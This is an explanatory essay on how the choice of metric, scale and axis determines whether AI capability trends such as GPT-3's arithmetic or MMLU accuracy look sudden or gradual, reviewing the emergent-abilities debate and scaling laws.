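# How the choice of metric decides whether an AI trend looks continuous

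## What it means for an AI trend to look continuous

Researchers usually present progress in artificial intelligence as a curve, with a score on the vertical axis and the systems' size, cost or date on the horizontal axis. The shape of that curve depends partly on the systems and partly on which score the researchers picked. The same models on the same tasks can improve steadily on one metric but stay near zero on another for most of the range and then rise sharply. This matters to anyone who forecasts AI or prepares for it, because an abrupt change may come without any of the warning that a gradual trend gives.

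LaMDA is a family of Google language models, which are programs that predict how a text continues. The models range from 2.1 million to 137 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training tunes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) examines their results on arithmetic, unscrambling words and transliterating phonetic symbols. The error rate stayed close to 100% up to about 27 billion parameters, then dropped. But the models' loss on the same tasks, which reflects how much probability they gave to the right answer, was already improving while the error rate was flat. The loss curve is not perfectly smooth either, as it has an "elbow" at the size where the error rate starts to fall. Still, anyone who looked only at the error rate would have wrongly concluded that the first four orders of magnitude of growth had made no difference.

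### Loss, scaling laws and benchmarks

Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a test text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The penalty at that point is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is 0.69 for a probability of one half, 1.39 for one quarter, and zero for certainty. Loss is the average of these penalties, measured in units called nats, and lower is better.

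Much of the case for smooth AI progress rests on how regularly the loss falls. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that, across models of many sizes, loss is proportional to N^(−0.076), where N is the number of parameters, as long as neither data nor training time is the bottleneck. Similar power laws hold for the amount of training data (exponent −0.095) and for compute, the total arithmetic that training takes (−0.050). Some of these trends span more than seven orders of magnitude. The exponents are small, so doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95, and halving the loss takes about 10,000 times as many parameters, according to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026).

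The straight lines in scaling-law plots appear only on logarithmic axes. On ordinary axes, a power law falls steeply and then flattens. It also cannot hold forever, because text is never fully predictable, so the loss must level off above zero. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the study that produced the Chinchilla model, therefore fitted the formula L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, in which L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain at any scale.

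Most people want to know what a model can do, which loss on general text measures only indirectly. Researchers test this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an agreed way of scoring the answers. The most common score is accuracy, the share of questions the model gets right. The LaMDA tasks come from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 such tests.

A smooth loss curve guarantees very little about any one skill. Kaplan and colleagues warned of this, comparing loss to the growth of an economy, which doesn't reveal the particular inventions behind it. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, compared it to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than individual days. Suppose a skill affects one token in 10,000, and the loss on those tokens falls from 5 nats to zero between one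 model and the next. The overall loss would fall by only 0.0005 nats, too little to see on the graph.

### Sharp and unpredictable are different complaints

Wei and colleagues (2022) called the abrupt cases emergent abilities. They defined these as abilities that smaller models lack and larger models have, and added that one therefore could not have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a graph, performance stays near random up to some critical scale and then rises well above random. The idea goes back to the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay on how large systems acquire properties that their parts do not have. According to Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, their definition added unpredictability and the size of the increase to older ones.

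That "therefore" joins two claims, and one can be true without the other. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) called them sharpness (the ability seems to appear all at once) and unpredictability (nobody could have predicted the scale at which it would appear). They argued that the choice of metric produces both. The debate continues. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that metric choice explains some of the reported jumps but not others.

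A curve can rise sharply and still be predictable. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) plotted four BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent, at higher resolution than the original analyses. The jumps became smooth S-shaped curves, steep in the middle, and results from models that scored only slightly above chance were often enough to forecast where the steep part would come.

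Forecasts can also be wrong when the curve is smooth, as they were in two studies of model loss. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted a power law without a floor to small models and found that it put the loss of a 12-billion-parameter model 0.50 nats too low. That is a large error, given that doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5%. Adding a floor does not fully fix the problem. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the Chinchilla formula, which includes a floor, and found that its predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened between the models used for fitting and the models to be predicted.

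Wei and colleagues were aware of the metric problem, which is why they computed the loss on the LaMDA tasks. They kept the label "emergent" because the falling loss didn't show at what scale accuracy would start to rise sharply. This is a fair argument that the rise was unpredictable, but it gives much weaker support to the idea that the models themselves changed suddenly.

### Why nobody is really arguing about continuity

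In mathematics, a function is continuous if it has no breaks. Data from a handful of models is not enough to tell whether a curve has breaks, because both broken and unbroken curves can pass through any finite set of points. For example, GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model family, came in eight sizes, with none between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. DeepMind's Gopher family had none between 7.1 billion and 280 billion.

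*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proposes re-scoring a benchmark with a continuous measure, such as the probability given to the right answer, and treating any remaining discontinuity as evidence of a genuine one. The logic is sound, but with a thirteenfold gap between neighbouring models, the test can't distinguish a discontinuity from a steep climb.

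When people call an AI trend discontinuous, they generally use the word loosely, to mean that the curve is steep, that it bends, or that the latest point is far from the trend of the earlier points. All three depend on how the vertical axis spaces the scores.

### Three things one can do to a score

Suppose a tester records how many problems each of five models solves in an hour, where each model was trained with ten times the compute of the one before.

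| Model | Problems per hour | Doublings since A | Minutes per problem | At least 10 per hour? | Complaints per 100 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 60 | no | 9 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 30 | no | 9 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 15 | no | 4 |
| D | 8 | 3 | 7.5 | no | 6 |
| E | 16 | 4 | 3.75 | yes | 5 |

**Re-expression** means applying a strictly increasing continuous function to the same measurements, which keeps their order but changes their spacing. Doublings are the logarithm of the speed. Minutes per problem are 60 divided by the speed, which becomes an increasing function with a minus sign in front. Measured in problems per hour, progress is accelerating, with gains of 1, 2, 4 and 8. Measured in doublings, it is steady. Measured in minutes saved per problem, it is slowing, with gains of 30, 15, 7.5 and 3.75. Forecasts change too. A straight line through models C and D predicts 12 problems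 an hour for E if it is fitted to the speeds, and 16 if it is fitted to the doublings. Fitted to the minutes, it predicts zero minutes per problem, which is infinite speed. Model E solves 16 problems an hour, so it beats the first forecast, matches the second and falls short of the third.

Any strictly rising series of scores can be rescaled to plot as a straight line. Let the scores be y₁ < y₂ < … < yₙ at horizontal positions x₁ < x₂ < … < xₙ. Define a function f that sends y₁ to x₁, y₂ to x₂ and so on, and join these points with straight segments. The function is continuous and strictly increasing, and a plot of f(y) against x is a straight line. The same method can produce a bend anywhere.

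An analyst who chooses the function after seeing the data can therefore easily produce a straight line. The lines of Kaplan and colleagues are more informative because a single function, the logarithm, straightens dozens of points at once and helps predict the next one. A custom-made f has as many adjustable parameters as there are data points, and it offers no information about how a sixth model will perform.

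Re-expressing a curve with a continuous function f cannot remove a jump or add one. If the true curve jumps from 3 to 7 at some model size, the re-expressed curve jumps from f(3) to f(7), and these are still different numbers. But f can change how large the jump looks by bringing the two values very close together, and it can stretch a short climb until it looks like a jump. Re-expression also preserves order, so a model that scored worse than its smaller sibling still scores worse. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) found that benchmark curves that reverse direction, or show no trend at all, are common.

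Rescaling cannot separate scores that are all exactly zero, because it turns them all into the same number, or, in the case of a logarithm, leaves them undefined. This problem is very common with hard benchmarks. A model that can answer one question in a thousand will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten, just like a model that can answer none. Distinguishing the two models requires more questions or a return to the underlying probabilities.

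**Coarsening** discards information. The "at least 10 per hour" column records only pass or fail, so a perfectly steady series becomes four failures and a success. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) describes the general case, in which a hidden score grows as a·log s + b with scale s and the benchmark reports only whether that score exceeds a threshold. The reported result then jumps from 0 to 1, although the hidden score grows without a jump. Zhao therefore treats the series of models, the distribution of tasks and the metric as parts of the definition of what one is measuring.

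Real benchmarks average over many questions, which softens the step by an amount that depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* describes an athlete training to clear a one-metre hurdle, whose jumps get gradually higher while the chance of clearing it rises sharply. Suppose, for illustration, that the average jump rises from 80 to 90, 100, 110 and 120 centimetres. If individual jumps vary around the average with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, the chance of success goes from roughly zero to 2%, 50%, 98% and almost 100%. With a standard deviation of 20, it rises almost in a straight line, from 16% to 31%, 50%, 69% and 84%. So a pass mark produces an abrupt curve only when the attempts vary little or the questions are similar in difficulty.

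A coarser metric can also hide a sudden improvement. An athlete who improves overnight from 50 centimetres to 85, with the smaller spread, still fails almost every time. Averaging has a similar effect. If a skill appears suddenly but affects only one token in 10,000, the overall loss barely changes.

**Substitution** replaces the quantity with another that can't be calculated from it. No formula turns problems per hour into complaints per hundred solutions, so the last column of the table can follow its own pattern, which is flat at first, then improves sharply, then partly relapses. Going from loss on general text to accuracy on a benchmark is a substitution. The LaMDA comparison is a milder one, because both scores come from the same models on the same tasks. But average loss depends on how much probability the right answer received, and exact match depends on whether the model produced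 it, so neither average determines the other. When someone replaces one graph with another and the jump disappears, it matters which of the three operations they performed, because the two graphs contain the same facts after a re-expression but may measure different things after a substitution.

### "Better", "sped up" and "twice as good"

If a metric can always be re-expressed, we need a reason to prefer one spacing of its values to another. In 1946, the psychologist S. S. Stevens gave the standard vocabulary for this, classifying scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing their meaning.

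On an ordinal scale, such as the one used for mineral hardness, only the order of the values has meaning, and any strictly increasing function preserves that order. Such a scale can show that one model is better than another, but not by how much. On an interval scale, such as Celsius, equal differences also represent equal amounts. Multiplying by a positive constant or adding a constant preserves this property, as in converting to Fahrenheit, but taking logarithms does not. The claim that progress sped up requires at least an interval scale, because it compares one gain with another. The claim that one model is twice as good as another requires a ratio scale, which also has a true zero, as length does. Celsius has no true zero, so 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C.

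The same number can be on different scales for different purposes. A model with 60% accuracy answers twice as many questions correctly as a model with 30%, so accuracy is a ratio scale for counting correct answers. As a measure of ability, it may be only ordinal, meaning that it ranks models without showing how far apart they are. Going from 50% to 55% removes a tenth of the errors, while going from 90% to 95% removes half of them, and we can't tell from the scores alone whether these are equal steps in skill. Calling an accuracy curve "sharp" assumes an answer to that question. Researchers who build capability indexes, which merge many benchmarks into one number, are trying to create a scale on which such comparisons make sense.

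Loss has a natural zero, but Kaplan and colleagues suggest that its distance from the floor, the lowest achievable loss, may be more meaningful. Their very rough guess puts that floor at 1.7 nats per token for ordinary text. A fall from 2.0 to 1.9 is then a 5% improvement measured from zero and a 33% improvement measured from the floor. The choice of starting point changes ratios like these but not differences, so the fall is 0.1 nats either way.

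### The other axis

The horizontal axis is as much a choice as the vertical axis discussed so far. Most of these plots space model size or compute logarithmically. Ganguli and colleagues give GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition as 8% at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion, a well-known jump. On a linear axis, seven of GPT-3's eight sizes fall in the leftmost 8% of the graph, and the jump becomes a long ramp. The model gained less accuracy per added billion parameters over that stretch (about 0.4 percentage points) than on the way up to 13 billion (about 0.6).

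The shape of a trend can also depend on what the horizontal axis measures. Wei and colleagues plotted results against compute, parameters and loss-like scores on Wikipedia text. The curves had similar shapes, but they attributed this to developers having scaled all of these together, and warned that it might not last. There were already exceptions. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM scored above chance while LaMDA at 137 billion and GPT-3 at 175 billion did not, so on a parameter axis the ability appears and then disappears. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) puts training loss on the horizontal axis and finds that abilities appear once it drops below a certain value.

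Most public graphs plot progress against calendar time, which is the messiest axis because it combines growth in compute, better methods and companies' decisions about when to release. If a company releases nothing for six months and then releases one strong model, progress looks like a jump even if the company's internal versions improved every week.

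## Arithmetic in GPT-3: exact answers against partial credit

GPT-3's jump from 8% to 80% in three-digit addition is one of the easiest reported emergent abilities to analyze, because each sum has a single right answer that a grader can check digit by digit. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute such jumps mainly to metrics that give no partial credit. They also note that many tests have too few questions, which makes weak models look completely unable to do the task, and that researchers have too few large models to plot. Their paper won an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in 2023.

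### From loss to whole answers

The argument starts from the loss per token and assumes that it falls as a power law in the number of parameters N:

loss = (c/N)^a

The constants c and a are positive. The loss is 1 nat when N equals c, and a sets how fast the loss falls as N grows. The formula lets the loss approach zero, which suits arithmetic because the question fully determines the answer. Schaeffer and colleagues use this form for illustration and say their argument doesn't depend on it.

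Undoing the logarithm in the definition of loss gives the probability of the right token:

p = exp(−(c/N)^a)

Now suppose that an answer has L tokens, that the model must get all of them right, and that success on one token is independent of success on the others. The probabilities then multiply:

exact-match accuracy ≈ p^L = exp(−L(c/N)^a)

Token edit distance adds up the mistakes instead. Its expected value is L(1 − p) if we ignore answers that are too long or too short. For a five-token answer, the numbers are as follows.

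| Chance of getting each token right (p) | Loss per token (−ln p) | Chance of getting all five right (p⁵) | Minus the log of that chance | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 3.47 | 2.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 1.78 | 1.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

When p rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the model makes one fewer mistake per answer, and exact-match accuracy rises by 14 percentage points. When p rises from 0.7 to 0.9, the same reduction in mistakes raises accuracy by 42 points.

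The fourth column is five times the second. In general, minus the log of accuracy equals L(c/N)^a, which is also a power law. On logarithmic axes it is a straight line, parallel to the line for the loss. The logarithm re-expresses the accuracy scores in this way for answers of any length.

Taking the logarithm of exact-match accuracy works only if the model gets some answers right. Suppose the loss per token is 1.2 nats at 1 billion parameters and halves whenever the model gets four times larger (a scaling exponent a of 0.5). Exact-match accuracy on five-token answers is then 0.25% at 1 billion parameters, 5% at 4 billion, 22% at 16 billion, 47% at 64 billion and 69% at 256 billion. On a test of 100 questions, the smallest model would score zero 78% of the time, and zero has no logarithm. On 10,000 questions it would get about 25 right, which is enough to plot. Edit distance needs far less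 data, because each question has five tokens to check and the smallest model gets 30% of them right.

Longer answers make the curve steeper when accuracy is plotted against p, but not when it is plotted against the logarithm of model size, as in the published graphs. Multiplying the loss by L has the same effect as multiplying c by L^(1/a), so the curve keeps its shape and shifts to the right, by a factor of 25 in the example. A model with 64 billion parameters gets whole answers right as often as a model with 2.6 billion gets a single token right. The curve for short answers looks gradual partly because its flat section falls at model sizes too small to appear on the graph.

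Under this formula, the answer length L determines the model size at which accuracy rises, and the exponent a determines how steeply it rises. For GPT-3's accuracy on addition to go from 8% to 80% while the model grows thirteenfold, a must be about 0.93, whatever the value of L. Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of 0.076 for text in general. With that exponent, raising accuracy on five-token answers from 17% to 59% would require about nine million times as many parameters. All-or-nothing scoring can explain why the smaller models seemed unable to add. But the steep rise also requires the models' loss on digits to fall much faster than their loss on ordinary text, which the choice of metric does not explain.

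Schaeffer and colleagues concede in a footnote that the independence assumption is false, and in an appendix that the error rate isn't the same for every token. Independence matters because the exact-match score depends on how mistakes are spread across questions, as well as on how many there are. Suppose a model gets 70% of all digits right. If the mistakes fall independently, 17% of its five-digit answers are entirely right. If they all fall in the same 30% of questions, perhaps those with awkward carries, 70% of its answers are entirely right and exact match gives the same score as per-digit accuracy. Schaeffer and colleagues defend their approximation on the grounds that its curves look like the published ones.

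### Rescoring GPT-3's sums

Schaeffer and colleagues then tested the idea on real outputs from the four sizes of GPT-3 that OpenAI offered through its API in March 2023, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. They showed the models two solved examples, then had them multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers. As model size increased, exact-match accuracy on answers of four or five digits stayed low and then rose sharply. Token edit distance, calculated from the same outputs, improved steadily.

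Since the outputs were the same, the difference between the two graphs can only come from the scoring. Exact match records only whether an answer's edit distance is zero, so a model that improves from four wrong digits to one gets no credit.

Next, they generated more questions and went back to exact match. All four models, including the smallest, now scored above chance. Each extra digit in the answer multiplied accuracy by about the same factor, as p^L implies. This is useful evidence on the independence problem, because if all the mistakes fell in the same questions, longer answers would be no harder to get entirely right than shorter ones.

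The experiment covered only four models, and the largest was 26 times the size of the next, so the results can't rule out a sudden improvement between the sizes tested. They do show that the small models were already improving with size, which wasn't visible in the accuracy graph.

### Counting jumps in BIG-Bench

Researchers had also reported jumps on tasks other than arithmetic. For most of these, Schaeffer and colleagues could not obtain the models' outputs, so they analysed published BIG-Bench results. They reasoned that jumps caused by real changes in the models should appear under any reasonable metric for a given task and model family, whereas jumps caused by the choice of metric should appear mainly under particular metrics.

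To find candidates, they used an "emergence score" that the BIG-Bench researchers had devised. The score is the gap between a model family's best and worst results, divided by a typical step from one model size to the next (the square root of the median squared step). It is positive if the best result comes from a larger model than the worst. Results of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 give an emergence score of 4, while results of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 50 give 49. At most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence.

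A high emergence score only suggests a jump, so they also used a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had compiled by hand. These abilities fell under four metrics, two of which accounted for more than 92% of the cases. One was exact string match, which is another name for exact-match accuracy. The other was multiple choice grade, which is 1 if the model gives the right option the highest probability and 0 otherwise.

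These counts are weaker evidence than they look. Several of the 39 metrics measure gender bias rather than success at a task, and each metric counts once however many tasks use it. The 92% is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-Bench uses those two metrics. If most tasks use them, most jumps will appear under them even if the choice of metric has no effect. Schaeffer and colleagues reply in part that BIG-Bench often scores a task in several ways, and that the other metrics showed no jumps.

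A more direct test keeps the tasks and models fixed and changes only the metric. BIG-Bench included LaMDA's outputs, so Schaeffer and colleagues took tasks on which its multiple choice grade jumped and rescored them by Brier score. The jumps disappeared. To see how this can happen, suppose that successive models give the right answer to a two-option question a probability of 0.40, 0.49 and 0.51. Their grades are 0, 0 and 1, but their squared errors are 0.36, 0.26 and 0.24, so by squared error most of the improvement came before the grade changed. The result also extends the argument beyond long answers, since a multiple-choice question requires only one choice. However, the Brier score does not always remove jumps, and it failed to smooth some later exam results.

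Chance may also account for some of the reported jumps. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families. Schaeffer and colleagues put the number of combinations at about a million, but their figures multiply to 88,000, and each task uses only some of the metrics. Even so, anyone who searches that many curves for a jump will probably find some that are noise.

### Making jumps appear in vision models

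If a metric can create a jump, researchers should be able to produce one on purpose. Schaeffer and colleagues tried this with image models because they knew of no reports of abrupt abilities in such models.

The researchers trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, on a standard collection of small photographs. The average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. They then defined a new metric, the share of images with an error below a chosen cutoff. For some cutoffs, this share stayed near zero and then rose sharply. Networks that classify handwritten characters showed a similar effect when they got credit only for classifying every image in a group correctly. A third experiment, on handwritten digits, produced an especially clear jump when the researchers also plotted only a few model sizes.

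These experiments show that the choice of metric alone can produce a graph like the published ones. An abrupt change in the models could produce the same graph, so the experiments don't show what caused any particular published one.

### What they did not claim

Some of the publicity made broader claims than the experiments on sums and handwritten characters support. In *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), Schaeffer said of artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities), "If it emerges, we should be able to see it coming."

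Schaeffer and colleagues wrote in the preprint that metric choice was "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities, but softened this to "possibly responsible for some" in the published version. They state there that language models may well have emergent abilities, and that some may appear abruptly, for instance because the power law governing the loss has a break. They also note that they could not query several models with reported jumps, including PaLM and Gopher.

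They raise another limitation that deserves more attention. The best metric arguably depends on what people value, and they knew of no study of whether people's judgements have a threshold. If users find a half-right answer worthless, all-or-nothing scoring measures the model's usefulness to them quite accurately.

### "38, and nothing else"

Jason Wei objects to partial credit in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, pointing out that someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but giving it partial credit doesn't help to test whether the model can add, and any rule for awarding that credit would be arbitrary.

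Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* gives the intuition for partial credit, suggesting that for 100 + 278 an answer of 376 seems much more accurate than −9.34. That is true, but token edit distance doesn't measure closeness in value. If the right answer is 200, then 199 is off by one but has three wrong digits, while 900 is off by 700 but has only one. Two sensible systems of partial credit would rank these answers in opposite orders, so Wei has a point about arbitrariness.

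The objection is much weaker when partial credit is used for forecasting, because half-right sums can carry information about the next model even if nobody wants them. Wei accepts this and says that a smooth substitute metric would be very significant if it made the exact-match score predictable, but Wei had seen no substantial evidence that one could.

Wei also gives cases in which changing the metric doesn't remove the jump. On the phonetic transliteration task, the loss itself has a large kink. On some other BIG-Bench tasks, several metrics with partial credit rise sharply at the same model size as the strict metric. Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, similarly told Quanta Magazine that jumps remain in the literature even with continuous metrics or single-step tasks. These examples are direct evidence against the view that every jump comes from the metric, but they don't change the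 result for GPT-3's arithmetic.

On certain tasks, performance gets worse over several model sizes and then rises sharply. The formula p^L can't produce this pattern from a steadily rising p, because p^L rises whenever p does. Wei's last example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user has the model write out its reasoning before answering. This makes small models do worse and large models do much better. Re-expressing the scores can't change which of two is higher, so the change in which method works better is real. But it may not be sudden, because two gradual curves can cross.

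### Tasks that need many steps to go right

The computer scientist Boaz Barak, writing on the blog Windows on Theory, agrees that many abrupt curves disappear under another metric, as the hurdle example shows. But he doesn't think all emergent abilities are a mirage, because many real tasks, especially those that involve reasoning, are like the five-digit sum. They require several steps in a row to go right, and one mistake can make everything after it wrong.

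Suppose a task takes 100 steps and any error ruins it. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time completes 5% of such tasks. At 99% per step it completes 37%, and at 99.9% it completes 90%. The strict metric is appropriate for someone who needs the finished product, because a model that completes 5% of tasks is useless to them and one that completes 90% is dependable. In this case, the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues use to explain away jumps is a reason to expect them.

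Partial credit can even be more misleading than exact match here. On a graph of success per step, the move from 99% to 99.9% is barely visible, so a reader might reasonably conclude that progress had stopped just as a long task was becoming feasible. Exact match doesn't show the early progress on such a task. Plotting the logarithm of the error rate per step would show both stages, if the steps are known.

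Barak's second point is that for many complex tasks, people may not know how to break the work into simpler parts with predictable success rates, especially before anyone has solved the task. With addition, the parts are the digits of the answer, which people can identify before any model attempts the sum. Even a perfect forecast of the next model's loss might therefore not reveal which new tasks that model will be able to do. The essayist Gwern Branwen made a similar complaint in a passage that a commenter quoted in the LessWrong discussion of Schaeffer and colleagues. Gwern argued that one can extrapolate loss as far as one likes without learning at what loss a model could hack into computers.

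This is the best objection, but the 100-step calculation overstates it because it assumes that no mistake is ever repaired. A person or program that checks its work can catch some mistakes. If a model with 97% reliability per step repairs half its errors, its effective reliability is 98.5%, and it completes 22% of the tasks instead of 5%. A warning also doesn't require a full list of steps. Another commenter on LessWrong, an online forum, gave the example of designing a pathogen. An AI that can do 90% of the work may be harmless, while one that can do all of it may be catastrophic, but a continuous measure of the skill could still provide a warning at 90%.

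### Partial credit and hindsight

Matthew Barnett posted the paper by Schaeffer and colleagues on LessWrong on 2 May 2023. Much of the discussion there was about whether partial credit was a natural way to score these tasks or whether the researchers had picked it because it made the jumps disappear.

One critic argued that jumps are interesting because they appear on metrics people chose without thinking about scaling. Accuracy is an obvious choice, and it often matches what people are rewarded for in the real world. Token edit distance was introduced only after people had seen the jump. Since any rising curve can be straightened in hindsight, the critic saw little merit in finding a metric that does so.

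A defender replied that accuracy deserves only a weak presumption for having come first, since someone who had never heard of emergence could still want to reward nearly correct answers. Examiners often mark answers right or wrong, but the defender suggested this may be because it takes less effort and because they can't see the probabilities a student assigns to different answers. As a test, the defender predicted that progress on most benchmarks should continue without jumps if researchers keep using token edit distance and Brier score. The critic later asked what these metrics had successfully predicted in the two and a half years since.

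The charge of hindsight applies more to the arithmetic results than to the LaMDA results. For arithmetic, Schaeffer and colleagues adapted token edit distance from a standard measure for comparing strings and applied it to a jump they already knew about. For LaMDA, they used Brier score, which dates from 1950 and was already one of BIG-Bench's own metrics. They didn't adjust a curve to each task in either case, a method that can make any trend look smooth. Both metrics came from existing ideas and could have failed to smooth the results. This makes them reasonable descriptions of past models, but they may still forecast badly.

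Rescoring the same outputs is good evidence about sharpness because only the metric changes. The paper's vision experiments and emergence scores also concern sharpness. The extra arithmetic questions are the main evidence on unpredictability, since they show that small models gave a detectable signal before the jump. But Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed predictions about how metrics behave. They did not use the smaller models to forecast the 175-billion-parameter model's score and then check the forecast.

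In the earlier example, the loss is 1.2 nats at 1 billion parameters and 0.6 at 4 billion. An analyst who expects it to halve with each further quadrupling of parameters would forecast 47% exact-match accuracy at 64 billion. If the loss instead falls by only a third each time, the actual accuracy will be 26%. The falling loss lets the analyst see early that the ability is coming, which scores of zero on a small test would not have shown, but the analyst could easily be wrong about when it will become reliable.

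A LessWrong commenter compared the claim that models will suddenly become competent hackers at a known amount of training compute with the claim that they will do so at an amount nobody can foresee. Both are worrying, but the second is much worse for safety, because nobody can prepare for a particular date. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the abilities remain unpredictable in the sense that the paper doesn't explain which metrics will show a jump, or when. The formula partly answers which metrics will, since it identifies those that require many tokens to be right at once. To answer when, researchers have to commit to a forecast before they see the larger model's score, as some have since done for code and maths.

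## Multiple-choice exams: why a continuous score does not always smooth the curve

A model can get most digits of a sum right and still be marked wrong, which can make its progress look sudden. Accuracy on multiple-choice exams can also stay flat and then rise suddenly, but partly correct answers don't explain this, because the model usually answers with a single letter. The best-known example is MMLU, a benchmark of about 14,000 four-option questions on 57 academic and professional subjects. Random guessing scores 25%, and weaker models often do no better.

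Accuracy is still a coarse score. If the metric causes the jump, as Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023, a continuous score should show progress while accuracy is flat, but on MMLU it mostly doesn't.

### A threshold in the training loss

The main evidence comes from *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, by Zhengxiao Du and colleagues. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They saved copies of three of them (1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters) about every 43 billion training tokens and tested every copy on 12 datasets.

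Du and colleagues then plotted the scores against training loss instead of model size. On each dataset, the points from all three models fell on roughly the same curve. A small model trained for a long time scored about as well as a large model trained briefly if the two had the same loss. When they plotted the scores against compute, the three models followed different curves on most datasets.

On eight datasets, which cover trivia, reading comprehension, common sense and working out what a pronoun refers to, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, the Chinese exam C-Eval, the maths word problems of GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. On these, all three models scored at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then their scores began to rise.

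Du and colleagues therefore propose a new definition, in which an ability is emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. This is compatible with the older definition based on size. Suppose that, for a fixed amount of data, the loss is L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where N is the number of parameters, L∞ is the floor, and N₀ and α are constants. A model then reaches a threshold loss η when

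N = N₀(η − L∞)^(−1/α)

So a threshold in loss implies a threshold in size, but the closer the loss is to its floor, the more the model must grow to lower it by the same amount. With a floor of 1.7 and an α of 0.3, for example, lowering the loss from 2.3 to 2.2 takes 1.8 times as many parameters, while lowering it from 1.9 to 1.8 takes ten times as many.

The curve bends at a loss of 2.2, and scores rise gradually after that, so the study gives better evidence that the improvement was hard to foresee than that it was sudden. The 2.2 figure applies only to these models, because loss depends on the training text and how the developers split it into tokens.

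To check whether the accuracy metric had caused the bend, Du and colleagues rescored the saved copies on MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures. The probability of the correct choice stayed at chance until the loss reached the same threshold. The Brier score, where lower is better, was already falling before the threshold, though it improved more clearly after it. That early drop looks like the hidden progress that a continuous metric is supposed to reveal.

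They did not run this check on GSM8K, where a model writes out its working and gets credit only for the exact final answer. All-or-nothing scoring could still explain the flat stretch there, as it can for long sums.

### A better Brier score without any knowledge

Du and colleagues argue that the early fall in the Brier score was not progress on the exam. Their version of the score adds up the squared gaps between the probability the model gives each of the four options and the correct value, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. A model that is always certain of A is right a quarter of the time, because the right answers on MMLU are spread evenly over the four letters. Its penalty is 0 when it is right and 2 when it is wrong (1 for A and 1 for the right option), so its average penalty is 1.5.

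A model that gives every option 25% has a penalty of 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75 on every question. Its answers carry no more information than the first model's, but its Brier score is half as large. The table adds two more cases.

| Model's behaviour | Accuracy | Average probability of the correct choice | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always certain of A | 25% | 25% | 1.50 |
| Always 70% on A and 10% on each other option | 25% | 25% | 1.02 |
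| Always 25% on each option (ties broken at random) | 25% | 25% | 0.75 |
| Always certain, and right half the time | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |

For any model that ignores the question, the average Brier score is one half plus the sum of the squares of its four probabilities. If such a model starts with all its probability on A and gradually spreads it evenly across the four options, its score will improve smoothly from 1.5 to 0.75 without the model learning any answers. Real models do favour particular letters. *The Base-Rate Effect on LLM Benchmark Performance* (2024) found that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, was almost always right when the answer was A and almost always wrong otherwise.

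Du and colleagues conclude that no improvement should count while the Brier score is still above 0.75. As a general rule this is too strict, as the last row of the table shows. A model that is always certain must get 62.5% of the questions right just to match the Brier score of one that spreads its guesses evenly. But their conclusion holds for their own models, because accuracy and the probability of the correct choice were both at chance before the threshold. Hedging cannot change that probability, which is 25% in each of the first three rows.

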